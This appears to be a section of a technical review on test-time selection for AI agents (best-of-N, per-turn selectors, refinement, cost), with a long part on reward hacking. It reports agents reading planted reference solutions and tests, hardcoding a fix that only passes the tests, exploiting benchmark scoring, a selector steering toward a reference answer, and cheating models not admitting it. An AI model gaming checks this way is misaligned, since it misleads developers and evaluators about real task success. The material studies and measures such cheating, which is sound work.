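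Repeated votes matter in a knockout tournament because a single wrong decision eliminates a run. Suppose only one of 16 runs succeeded and each vote favours it over a failed run 70% of the time. With one vote per match, the successful run would win all four rounds 24% of the time. With eight votes per match and a coin flip to settle ties, it would do so 58% of the time if the votes' errors are independent.

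The complete method has a second part, Parallel-Distill-Refine, which starts new runs with access to summaries of earlier ones. Together, the two parts raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 46.9% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These gains are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because selection can only return an existing run, while refinement can produce a success after every earlier run has failed. The final score can therefore exceed the first pool's pass@N.

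Kang and colleagues' experiments help separate the two effects by testing refinement alone, using summaries in the same format. Each agent made one run, then started again in a fresh environment with a summary of its first attempt.

| Generator | Single run | Best-of-3 | One refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-4B | 38.8% | 34.7% | 41.5% |
| TMAX-9B | 50.0% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| TMAX-27B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 72.8% |

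For the 9-billion-parameter model, one refinement matched best-of-3 with two runs instead of three. Refinement also did better than selection for the smallest model, which then had to describe what happened in a run instead of deciding which run was best. More rounds of refinement brought little further benefit. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.5% of tasks after two rounds and 55.8% after three, while best-of-7 reached 59.2%. A refined run may inherit a wrong diagnosis from its summary, which independent runs don't use.

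Another form of refinement gives an agent the results of checks while it is still working. Sun and colleagues attached their verifier to a coding agent so that the agent could correct its work when a check failed. The agent solved 73 of 87 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 63, but the runs took about ten times as long. This gain is separate from the method's results in choosing among finished runs.

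Computer-use agents need a different kind of summary because much of the evidence is in screenshots. Behavior Best-of-N, a method from October 2025, writes a "behaviour narrative" for each run that describes what each action changed on the screen. A judge compares the narratives and picks a run. The method reached 69.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. A narrative can show that clicking "Save" only opened a dialog box, even if the agent treated the file as saved. It can still mislead the judge if the model that writes it misses a small change on the screen.

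Any summary may omit the detail a judge needs to assess a run. In the failed database run, the agent compared the new query's output with results from an altered copy of the database, then deleted the test files. If the judge saw only a summary stating that the outputs matched, it could not discover the problem.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) avoids this loss by giving another agent tools to search the complete runs. The agent can find the evidence it needs without loading every run into its context, and it uses no more compute than one additional run. On average across six benchmarks of long tasks, this method did better than existing ways of combining runs. The agent can also combine information from several runs into a new answer, so the gains don't come purely from selection.

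Shorter representations also make it practical to compare all the candidates in one prompt. With complete runs of 70 turns, a judge might have to read several hundred turns at once. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* found that comparing candidates together, called listwise comparison, worked best among the methods tested for choosing or merging results.

### The cost of more runs

Best-of-N multiplies the cost of generation, often the largest expense, by N. Running CodeMonkeys on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified cost $2,292, or about $4.58 per problem. Generating the candidate patches accounted for 60% of this, writing tests for 19%, and the final selection for only 6%. A better selector could therefore be worth using even if it cost several times as much, but with checks as slow as Agent-as-a-Verifier's, selection becomes more expensive than generation.

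Each run also needs its own environment, so best-of-3 takes three executions and one refinement takes two. Even if the runs are parallel, the system has to wait for the slowest one before comparing them all. If the agents act on a live service, the effects of the rejected runs remain. Five attempts to book the same flight could produce five bookings, and choosing the best transcript would not cancel the other four.

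Each additional run helps less than the last, even when the score is reliable. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proves that if a system keeps the best of several independent attempts, its Elo rating, a measure of how often it beats competitors, rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. Going from 10 to 20 attempts therefore raises the rating as much as going from 100 to 200. The paper also finds that, as budgets grow, running more parallel sessions works better than extending a single one.

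However, independent attempts are not always the best way to use a large budget. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model with a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks where a verifier could score every attempt. The system kept the best result in each case, and ten teams of ten cooperating agents beat 100 separate agents on ten of the tasks. Best-of-N over separate agents levelled off quickly even though the scores were reliable, so a better selector could not have removed this limit.

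## How much does picking the best action at every turn help?

When a system selects at every turn, each choice changes the states in which it makes the later ones. Bhandari and colleagues give an exact formula for the overall effect. It uses the values introduced earlier, V(s) and Q(s, a), which are the unaided generator's chances of success before and after taking action a in state s. For a run of limited length with no discount for delay, the formula is

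success rate with selection − success rate without it = average of Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)]

where the sum covers every turn t of a run and the average covers runs made with selection. Each chosen action moves the chance of success from V to Q. The environment's response then moves it again, but by zero on average. The chance starts at the unaided success rate and ends at 1 or 0, so the advantages of the chosen actions must add up to the whole difference between the two agents. Selection does no harm overall as long as this total is not negative on average.

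Bhandari and colleagues split each advantage into a sampling gain and a selection error. The sampling gain is how far the best of the N candidates exceeds the generator's average action, and the selection error is how far the chosen candidate falls short of the best. Suppose the generator's average action gives a 53% chance of success, and four candidates give 50%, 52%, 52% and 58%. The sampling gain is five points. If the selector picks one of the 52% actions, the selection error is six points, so the choice is one point worse than an average action. Drawing more candidates never lowers the expected sampling gain, but it can raise the selection error.

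The formula averages over the states the agent reaches with selection, which may differ from those it usually reaches without it. Suppose a selector's choices raise the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points per turn in familiar states and lower it by 1.2 points in unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the unaided agent's turns are in unfamiliar states, a test on its recorded runs would predict a gain of about 17 points over 40 turns. But if selection leads the agent into unfamiliar states on a third of its turns, the chance of success actually falls by about three points. Experimenters therefore cannot determine from recorded runs how well a selector will work, and have to make new runs with each selector.

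In one of Bhandari and colleagues' runs, the selector led the agent to fail a task that the generator alone completed in all four of its runs. The task was to merge user data from three sources and label conflicting values "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". At turn 4, six of the eight candidates used the right labels, but five of those wrote a script without running it, and the selector predicted that the sixth would crash. It instead picked a script that ran immediately but used the labels "a", "b" and "c". Two turns later, the agent checked its output against its own labels and found no errors. The selector then chose the only candidate that submitted the work, because the task appeared complete and verified.

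### Stronger models as selectors

Bhandari and colleagues tested two generators, K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (35 billion), on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four runs per task. The selector, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the full history and all the candidate commands before picking one. The success rates in the table are averages over the two selectors, and the ranges show the difference between them.

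| Generator | Candidates per turn | Success rate | Average turns | Output tokens, relative to no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

By the formula above, K2-Horizon's gain of 4.6 points over 41 turns means the average chosen action raised its chance of success by only about 0.1 points. Two candidates per turn performed about the same as one. Going from four candidates to eight clearly helped in only one of the four pairings. With Kimi-K3 as the selector, Qwen3.6 rose from 189 successes in 356 runs to 207. With DeepSeek as the selector, Qwen3.6 had 187 successes with four candidates and 186 with eight.

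Selection helped K2-Horizon mainly by keeping its runs within the context limit. The share that exceeded the limit fell from 4.2% to 1.1% with four candidates and 0.1% with eight, while wrong submissions stayed at about 20%. Fewer "agent errors" accounted for another 1.2 points of the gain with four candidates, but some of that may be luck, because the category covers failed sandboxes and crashed tests. For Qwen3.6, the gain came from fewer wrong submissions, which fell from 44.9% to 34.6% with eight candidates. But selection also takes time, so under the same eight-hour limit, the share of Qwen3.6 runs that timed out rose from 2.0% to 4.4%.

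Compared with a random pick from the same candidates, the selectors favoured actions that edited a file or ran a test over actions that only read files. In one task, the agent had to write a C program that did the same thing as a compiled one. K2-Horizon never wrote the required file in its four runs without selection. At turn 47 of a run with selection, one of its eight candidates drafted the program while most of the others kept analysing the original. The selector picked the draft, and the run succeeded. Runs with selection took 40% to 50% fewer turns because of choices like this and because the selectors favoured longer chains of commands.

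An AI judge also checked 360 runs on 36 hard tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. It found that 24% of K2-Horizon's unaided runs repeated a failed action at least three times without changing strategy, compared with 8% to 10% of runs with selection. For Qwen3.6, the share fell from 42% to about 25%. Failed runs also had fewer bad behaviours with selection, with the average falling from 3.9 to 2.7 for K2-Horizon and from 8.9 to 6.8 for Qwen3.6. The comparison somewhat favours selection for K2-Horizon, because the researchers chose tasks that its unaided runs had failed at least once. The judge may also have the same preferences as one of the selectors, because it was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

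Both selectors were stronger than the generators. In public tests with a different agent program, Kimi-K3 solved about 88% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 by itself, ten points more than K2-Horizon did with Kimi-K3 selecting its actions. Bhandari and colleagues give DeepSeek's score as 82% in one place and 90% in another. Using Kimi-K3 only as a selector did not save many tokens either. It wrote 67,000 to 98,000 tokens per run in that role, while K2-Horizon wrote 72,000 in a complete run on its own. A developer with access to Kimi-K3 would therefore probably do better to use it as the agent. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the weaker generators often propose better actions than the ones they would have taken.

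### One generator with different selectors

Kang and colleagues kept the generator fixed and changed the selector. The table lists the success rates of TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on the 98 tasks of TerminalBench-Lite. Without selection, the model succeeded in 50.0% of runs.

| Selector | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate with a valid format | — | 49.7% |
| TMAX-9B, picking from a list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
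| TMAX-9B, scoring candidates separately | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Distilled copy, comparing pairs | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, picking from a list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The first row shows that discarding malformed commands does not explain the gains. GPT-5.6 Sol and TMAX-9B both picked from a list of eight candidates, so the 17-point difference between them reflects how well they judged the actions. The 68.0% success rate also shows that TMAX-9B's candidates included enough good actions to succeed much more often than TMAX-9B did alone. Doubling the number of candidates added 3.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and less than two points with any other selector in the table.

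TMAX-9B judged its own actions best by comparing them in pairs, but the selector then generated about 126,000 tokens per run, compared with 7,000 when scoring each action separately and 600 when picking from a list. The gain of 4.8 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 10.2, so this result alone is not enough to conclude that self-selection helps. But Kang and colleagues ran ten comparisons of this kind with different models and benchmarks, and self-selection raised the success rate by 1.3 to 5.6 points in nine of them and left it unchanged in the other. Such a consistent pattern would rarely occur by chance, even though some of the comparisons used the same tasks. Self-selection can also help large models. In one of the nine, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, rose from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

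Kang and colleagues trained a copy of TMAX-9B on about 118,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons to make the distilled selector. It gained 7.1 points over no selection (confidence interval 1.4 to 12.9). However, the training did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where TMAX-9B succeeded in 26.6% of runs with the distilled selector, 27.3% with the original model as selector, and 21.7% without selection.

Distillation nearly halved the number of clear mistakes in the saved comparisons described earlier. Mistakes about what a command would do, or whether it could run in the current environment, fell by 37%. All other mistakes, such as overlooking visible evidence or accepting unfinished work, fell by 58%. The selector therefore learned to judge the agent's progress more easily than it learned to predict what a command would do. Prediction is harder to learn from another model's judgments because neither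 model runs the commands. Kang and colleagues suggest training selectors on the observed results of commands.

Having the selector do more work did not reliably help. When the distilled selector judged each pair five times, it wrote five times as much text, but the success rate fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. Asking it for a one-word preference with no reasoning raised success to 59.2%. Removing the reasoning lowered success by about two points with both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models, so the gain with the 9-billion-parameter model may be chance.

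### Trained critics and verifiers

A trained critic can score candidate actions directly. Zainullina and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, although the critic predicts each action's value without running it. In their tests on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems, using the critic to choose among four candidates at every turn raised success from 22.8% to 32.4% for a fine-tuned Qwen 72B model and from 22.0% to 29.2% for GPT-4o. Gains levelled off at about eight candidates. With fewer candidates, sampling actions more randomly helped, probably because it made the candidates differ more. With many candidates, randomness mattered little as long as it was not too low.

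Some selectors help only after training. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated household robots that follow instructions such as "Find a sports object and place it on the counter". At each step, a 3-billion-parameter model proposed 16 actions, and a verifier of the same size judged each one five times. The table lists average success rates on the LangR and EB-ALFRED benchmarks.

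| Verifier | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 44% |
| Same base model, no verifier training | 64% | 44% |
| Same base model, trained as a verifier | 71% | 49% |

The untrained verifier scored each action separately, one of the weaker methods in Kang and colleagues' tests, so it might have done better by comparing actions directly. To train the verifier, Singhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model insert plausible mistakes, such as picking up the wrong object, into successful runs and explain which actions were wrong. The trained verifier also raised a 72-billion-parameter model's success rate on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38%. But the specially trained 3-billion-parameter agent achieved 44% without a verifier, so training a small agent worked better than adding a verifier to a large one without that training.

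Even a perfect selector can pick a correct action only if one is among the candidates. Singhi and colleagues used o3 to estimate how often the candidates on LangR included at least one correct action. The share was 68% with two candidates, 79% with four and 89% with ten. If every step had been equally hard, 68% with two candidates would imply 99.7% with ten. The remaining failures must therefore be concentrated at steps where the agent rarely proposes a correct action, and drawing a few more candidates would not help much there.

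### Selecting only at uncertain turns

Bhandari and colleagues suggest selecting at only a few turns to reduce computation. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tests one such method, CATTS. At each step, the agent samples several actions and counts how often each one appears. If the votes mostly agree, it takes the most common action. If they are split, an arbiter model chooses among the candidates, given their vote counts. The agent measures disagreement by either the entropy of the votes, which is high when they are spread out, or the vote margin between the leading actions.

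With five candidates per step on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, majority voting succeeded 20.2% of the time and using the arbiter at every step succeeded 27.4% of the time. CATTS, which calls the arbiter only when the votes disagree enough, succeeded 32.0% of the time and called it on about 40% to 60% of steps. A likely reason it did better with fewer calls is that an arbiter sometimes overrules a correct majority, which CATTS prevents when the majority is large. On another benchmark, CATTS raised success from 42.4% with majority voting to 47.9% while using 12% fewer tokens. That result uses the best of several disagreement thresholds, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat.

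An agent that operates graphical programs must find the "Save" button on the screen as well as decide to click it. In *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a judge picks one of several proposed actions at each step, and a separate model then finds where on the screen to perform it. The complete system set new records on its benchmarks, but those results reflect both better choices and more accurate clicking, so they don't show how much the better choices helped on their own.

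### Spending computation on turns or on complete runs

Selection at every turn needs only one environment and can also be cheaper than repeating complete runs. Kang and colleagues compared the two with TMAX-9B, using the market price of a similar model to estimate the cost of all the generator's and selectors' input and output text. In the table, turn selection means choosing among eight actions with the distilled selector, and refinement means starting again with a summary of an earlier run.

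| Method | Success rate | Estimated cost per task | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn selection | 57.1% | $0.21 | 1 |
| Best of five complete runs | 57.1% | about $0.60 | 5 |
| Best of seven complete runs | 59.2% | at least $0.80 | 7 |
| Turn selection with one refinement | 60.2% | $0.40 | 2 |
| Turn selection, then best of three runs | 66.3% | $0.80 | 3 |

Turn selection matched best-of-5 over complete runs with about a third of the compute. Combining turn selection with best-of-3 beat best-of-7 over ordinary runs by seven points without using more compute. These compute estimates exclude training the distilled selector, but an undistilled selector combined with best-of-3 reached 61.2%. The comparison also relied on a weak judge of complete runs, because TMAX-9B had to judge its own. A better judge would increase the benefit of repeated runs.

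Picking among complete runs helped more when those runs used turn selection. Best-of-3 raised the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate by 9.2 points with the distilled selector, compared with 5.1 points without turn selection. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the rate by 3.1 points with turn selection but lowered it by 4.1 points without it. Runs with turn selection may be easier to judge, but some of the difference could be chance because there were only 98 tasks.

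Zainullina and colleagues also got their best results by combining one-step lookahead with choosing the best of several complete runs. For their Qwen model, lookahead alone scored 32.4%, about the same as the best of five ordinary runs (32.3%). Choosing the best of five runs made with lookahead raised the score to 40.0%, and the best of ten reached 44.1%. For GPT-4o, lookahead helped less than choosing the best of five runs, but the combination again reached 40.0%. Qwen's gains from the two methods overlapped slightly, perhaps because both relied on the same critic and so shared some of its errors.

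Whether it works better to select actions at every turn or to select among complete runs depends on the task. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of Agent-as-a-Verifier, tested each method on its own in *Agent-Editing World Model*. They used three sizes of Qwen3.5 as the generator, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose either among three actions at every turn or among up to three complete runs. Each cell gives the score for selecting at every turn, then the score for selecting among complete runs.

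| Benchmark | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 36.9 / 38.3 | 37.5 / 41.5 | 44.2 / 46.0 |
| DeepSearchQA (web search) | 63.8 / 68.5 | 69.1 / 72.2 | 72.0 / 74.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 27.7 / 24.7 | 31.5 / 32.6 | 44.9 / 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing existing software) | 33.1 / 33.3 | 35.8 / 38.3 | 42.8 / 43.5 |
| Doc2Repo (building software from scratch) | 33.4 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 32.5 | 43.7 / 43.7 |
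| NL2Repo (building software from scratch) | 15.6 / 10.0 | 17.3 / 16.4 | 24.5 / 22.3 |
| Average | 35.1 / 33.7 | 38.9 / 38.9 | 45.4 / 45.6 |

The two methods have almost equal averages, and both beat single runs, which averaged 28.5, 34.5 and 42.2. But selecting among complete runs did better in all six web-search comparisons, while selecting at every turn did better in five of the six comparisons on building software from scratch and tied in the other. A finished search ends with an answer and its evidence, which a judge can compare with the results of other searches. When an agent builds software from scratch, all three complete runs may have serious faults, and selecting at every turn can improve the single version it builds.

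### Rewriting actions instead of selecting them

Selection cannot produce an action that the generator never proposes. *Agent-Editing World Model* therefore tests EditAct, in which a second model labels each proposed action as critical, exploratory or noisy (unlikely to help). If the action is noisy, the second model writes a replacement and new reasoning, and both enter the agent's history. With a specially trained second model, EditAct averaged 41.8, 44.1 and 48.8 for the three generators, 3.2 to 6.7 points above the better of the two selection methods.

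Part of this advantage comes from the second model's training, which included 52 billion tokens of agent runs and related examples. It also has 35 billion parameters, so it can write better actions than the smaller generators. A fairer comparison uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro for both methods, with the 35-billion-parameter generator. Rewriting noisy actions scored 47.4 on BrowseComp, 45.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 46.3 on Doc2Repo, while choosing among three actions at every turn scored 44.2, 44.9 and 43.7. When the generator replaced the actions that the trained model labelled as noisy, it scored 36.2 on BrowseComp, below the 40.9 it scored without any help. Identifying bad actions was not enough on that benchmark because the generator could not write better replacements.

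## Does selection favour runs that cheat the check?

A selector can overrate a run by accident, or because the agent produced work that passes the check without completing the task. Suppose a fourth agent attempts the hypothetical calendar fix. It finds the expected test results and makes the program return the right answer only for 29 February 2028. The run passes every test, but the program will crash again on 29 February 2032.

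If a high score is due to random error, scoring the run again will usually expose it, but the fourth run would pass every time because it cheated the check. Cheating here means this kind of reward hacking by the agent, not value hacking, where selection exploits a critic's errors.

### How selection multiplies cheating

If 2% of an agent's runs cheat and a cheating run always gets the highest score, best-of-32 returns a cheating run whenever at least one of the 32 runs cheats. The chance of this is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%, which is about 24 times the rate without selection.

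Cheating runs often only tie with honest successes, however. A run that copies the reference solution gets the same test results as one that works the solution out. If a share c of runs cheat, a share p succeed honestly, and the system picks at random among the tied runs, it returns a cheating run with probability

c / (c + p) × (1 − (1 − c − p)^N)

The first factor limits the risk no matter how many runs the system draws, much as false positives limit accuracy. The table shows the chance that best-of-32 returns a cheating run when 2% of runs cheat and the selector ranks the cheats it catches below all other runs.

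| How the selector ranks cheating runs | 30% of runs succeed honestly | 5% | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above honest successes | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Level with honest successes | 6% | 26% | 48% |
| Below honest successes but above failures | under 0.01% | 10% | 48% |
| Catches 90%, ranks the rest above honest successes | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Catches 90%, ranks the rest level with them | 0.7% | 3% | 6% |

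Honest successes protect against cheating only on tasks that the agent can solve. Catching 90% of cheats helps on every task, but only as much as making cheats ten times rarer would. If the remaining cheats still score highest, drawing 320 runs brings the risk back to 47%.

The table also assumes that the agent is equally likely to cheat on every task. If the 2% average arises because the agent always cheats on 2% of tasks and never on the others, selection can't raise the rate. If the agent instead cheats in 20% of its runs on a tenth of the tasks, best-of-32 can raise the overall rate to about 10%.

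When a system selects at every turn, each candidate action is another chance to cheat. Suppose 0.1% of proposed actions would begin a successful cheat. An agent without selection would cheat in 4% of its 40-turn runs. If a selector chose among eight candidates at each turn and always preferred such actions, the rate would rise to 27%.

### How often agents cheat

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gave agents an opportunity to cheat in each of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 by adding a folder with the reference solution and the tests to their file system. Monitoring software recorded every time an agent opened or changed those files, so the measurement doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Five models attempted each task once under each of five prompts, which ranged from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table lists the share of runs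 in which the agent accessed the files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of a possible information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
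| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column, with its general warning against cheating, the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but rarely knows every available shortcut. The warning roughly halved the cheating rate for four of the models. Even so, if cheating runs always scored highest and cheating were equally likely on every task, best-of-8 would return a cheating run 75% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 97% without the warning. Each model made only one run per task and prompt, so the data can't show how evenly its cheating was spread across tasks.

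Some of the runs in the first column are mild cases. A note in the folder explained what the files were for, but the text printed in the paper did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The monitoring missed any cheating that did not involve the folder, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

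Agents cheated more on harder tasks, where honest successes are also rarer, so selecting among runs tied for the top score is much riskier on those tasks. If 60% of runs on an easy task succeed honestly and 1% cheat, about 2% of the top-scored runs are cheats. If 5% of runs on a hard task succeed honestly and 5% cheat, half of the top-scored runs are cheats.

Half of the first accesses occurred in the first quarter of a run. This timing matters for selection at every turn because an early choice can make later cheating more likely. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, *principled interpretability of reward hacking* found that the agent was more likely to cheat if it had looked at the environment's source code in its early turns. When the experimenters kept that action and resampled only what followed, the agent cheated notably more often than when they resampled the action too. A selector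 might therefore increase cheating by choosing an action that is not itself a cheat.

Cheating rates vary greatly with the kind of opportunity. Roth and colleagues also tested four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of those tasks, but on at most 2% of the programming problems in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). Of the four, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

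In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) published a benchmark that tests whether agents exploit weaknesses in a task's objective or scoring instead of completing the task. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and reports cheating rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across the benchmark's 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at a rate of 0.8%, best-of-32 would return a cheating run 23% of the time under the same worst-case assumptions as before.

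*CheatBench* (2026) covers ten categories of work, including mathematical research, coding and visual tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports *CheatBench* cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. The rate for Opus 5.5 is more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. *CheatBench* warns that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat planted in the benchmark.

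Attempts to cheat matter for selection only if they raise the score. The UK's AI Security Institute found that five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But attempts can fail, which is why a search of unusually high-scoring runs in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) missed many of them. The rate among successful runs is more relevant, and it can be lower. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, which found that models had looked up published solutions or overwritten tests in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

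### Benchmarks that agents can game

Agents can also cheat the hidden tests meant to show whether a selector chose well. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight agent benchmarks. It scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any task (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

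The team then automated the search for flaws. Their system, described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them, again without solving any tasks. In some benchmarks, the agent could reach the reference answers. In others, including SWE-bench Verified, the scoring program relied on results that the agent's submission could alter. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds.

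The Berkeley system could study a benchmark's scoring code before attacking it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested what agents could do without seeing that code. The researchers told three models to pass the checks on 1,860 terminal tasks without solving the tasks, and the models succeeded on 409 (22%). An AI judge separated cheats from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false positives in the first 49 exploitable tasks they reviewed.

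A benchmark counts an undetected cheat as a success, which inflates pass@N more than pass@1. If an agent can't solve a task honestly but cheats successfully in 1% of its runs, pass@1 on that task is 1% and pass@32 is 28%. Part of the selection gap may therefore come from cheating runs that the selector was right to reject. The benchmark would also score a selector higher for picking those runs than for avoiding them.

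These audits show that agents could have gamed the benchmarks used in selection experiments, but not that they did. Whether cheating explains the gains from selection depends on how many of the successful runs in those experiments involved cheating.

### Do selectors pick or reject cheating runs?

Bhandari and colleagues counted cheating in runs with and without selection at every turn. An AI judge inspected all 2,300 successful runs from their experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the full record of each run, the tests and the reference solution. It checked whether the agent had tampered with tests or scores, copied the reference solution, or retrieved answers from outside the environment.

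| Candidates per turn | Successful runs | Judged to be cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 430 | 4 (0.9%) |
| 4 | 931 | 9 (1.0%) |
| 8 | 939 | 4 (0.4%) |

Cheating can't explain the gains. In the pairing with the largest gain, Qwen3.6 with Kimi-K3 choosing among eight actions, the judge flagged none of the 207 successful runs for cheating, compared with two of the 169 without selection, so excluding the flagged runs slightly increases the gain.

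The counts are also far below what full amplification would produce. Suppose each cheat depended on one action and the selector always chose that action when it was among eight candidates. The cheating rate would then have risen from 0.9% to about 7%, or about 67 of the 939 successful runs instead of four. One possible reason it didn't rise that much is that the selectors were instructed to choose actions that made genuine progress on the task. But with so few cases, the experiment can't rule out a smaller effect, such as a doubling of the rate.

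In one case, the selector itself chose a shortcut. The task was to rank documents by similarity to a query and report the fifth. At turn 21, the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, on the grounds that the code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept picking actions that led to the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a selector that judges actions only by progress may favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous.

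Cheating might be more common where shortcuts are easier to find. On Roth and colleagues' version of the same 89 tasks, Kimi-K3, one of the two selectors, accessed the planted files in 22.7% of its own runs when it had no warning. A model that uses a shortcut as an agent might also approve it as a selector. Repeating Bhandari and colleagues' experiment with the planted files added would test this directly.

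No comparable before-and-after count has been found for best-of-N over complete runs, where the calculation predicts that selection amplifies cheating most directly. Selectors of complete runs do not necessarily check for cheating. For example, a run that copied the reference solution could score well on all three of Kwok and colleagues' criteria.

Sun and colleagues' verifier, which checks the delivered files, rejected one run that the benchmark had passed. The agent had to write a routine that found a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector faster than a standard library. For two-by-two matrices, the routine used a shortcut formula that can fail when the entries differ enormously in size. The benchmark's correctness tests tried only one matrix of each size, and its speed test never checked the answers. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one on which the routine gave a wrong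 eigenvector.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is a borderline case. The agent did not tamper with the tests, and its routine passed on 500 ordinary random matrices of each size. But it submitted the shortcut even after its own later test had revealed a failure. One run is also too few to estimate how often the verifier catches cheats. The verifier sometimes rejects correct work, so its rejections are not reliable evidence of cheating. On the document-ranking task, it rejected a successful run because a corrupted log entry no longer showed the version of a software package.

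Developers could probably catch many obvious cheats by having the selector check for them. Gabor and colleagues found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and that adding hidden tests helped only a little. Less obvious cheating is harder to detect, and Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which detectors were unreliable. Developers also can't rely on the agent to confess. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models that had cheated described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time when questioned afterwards.
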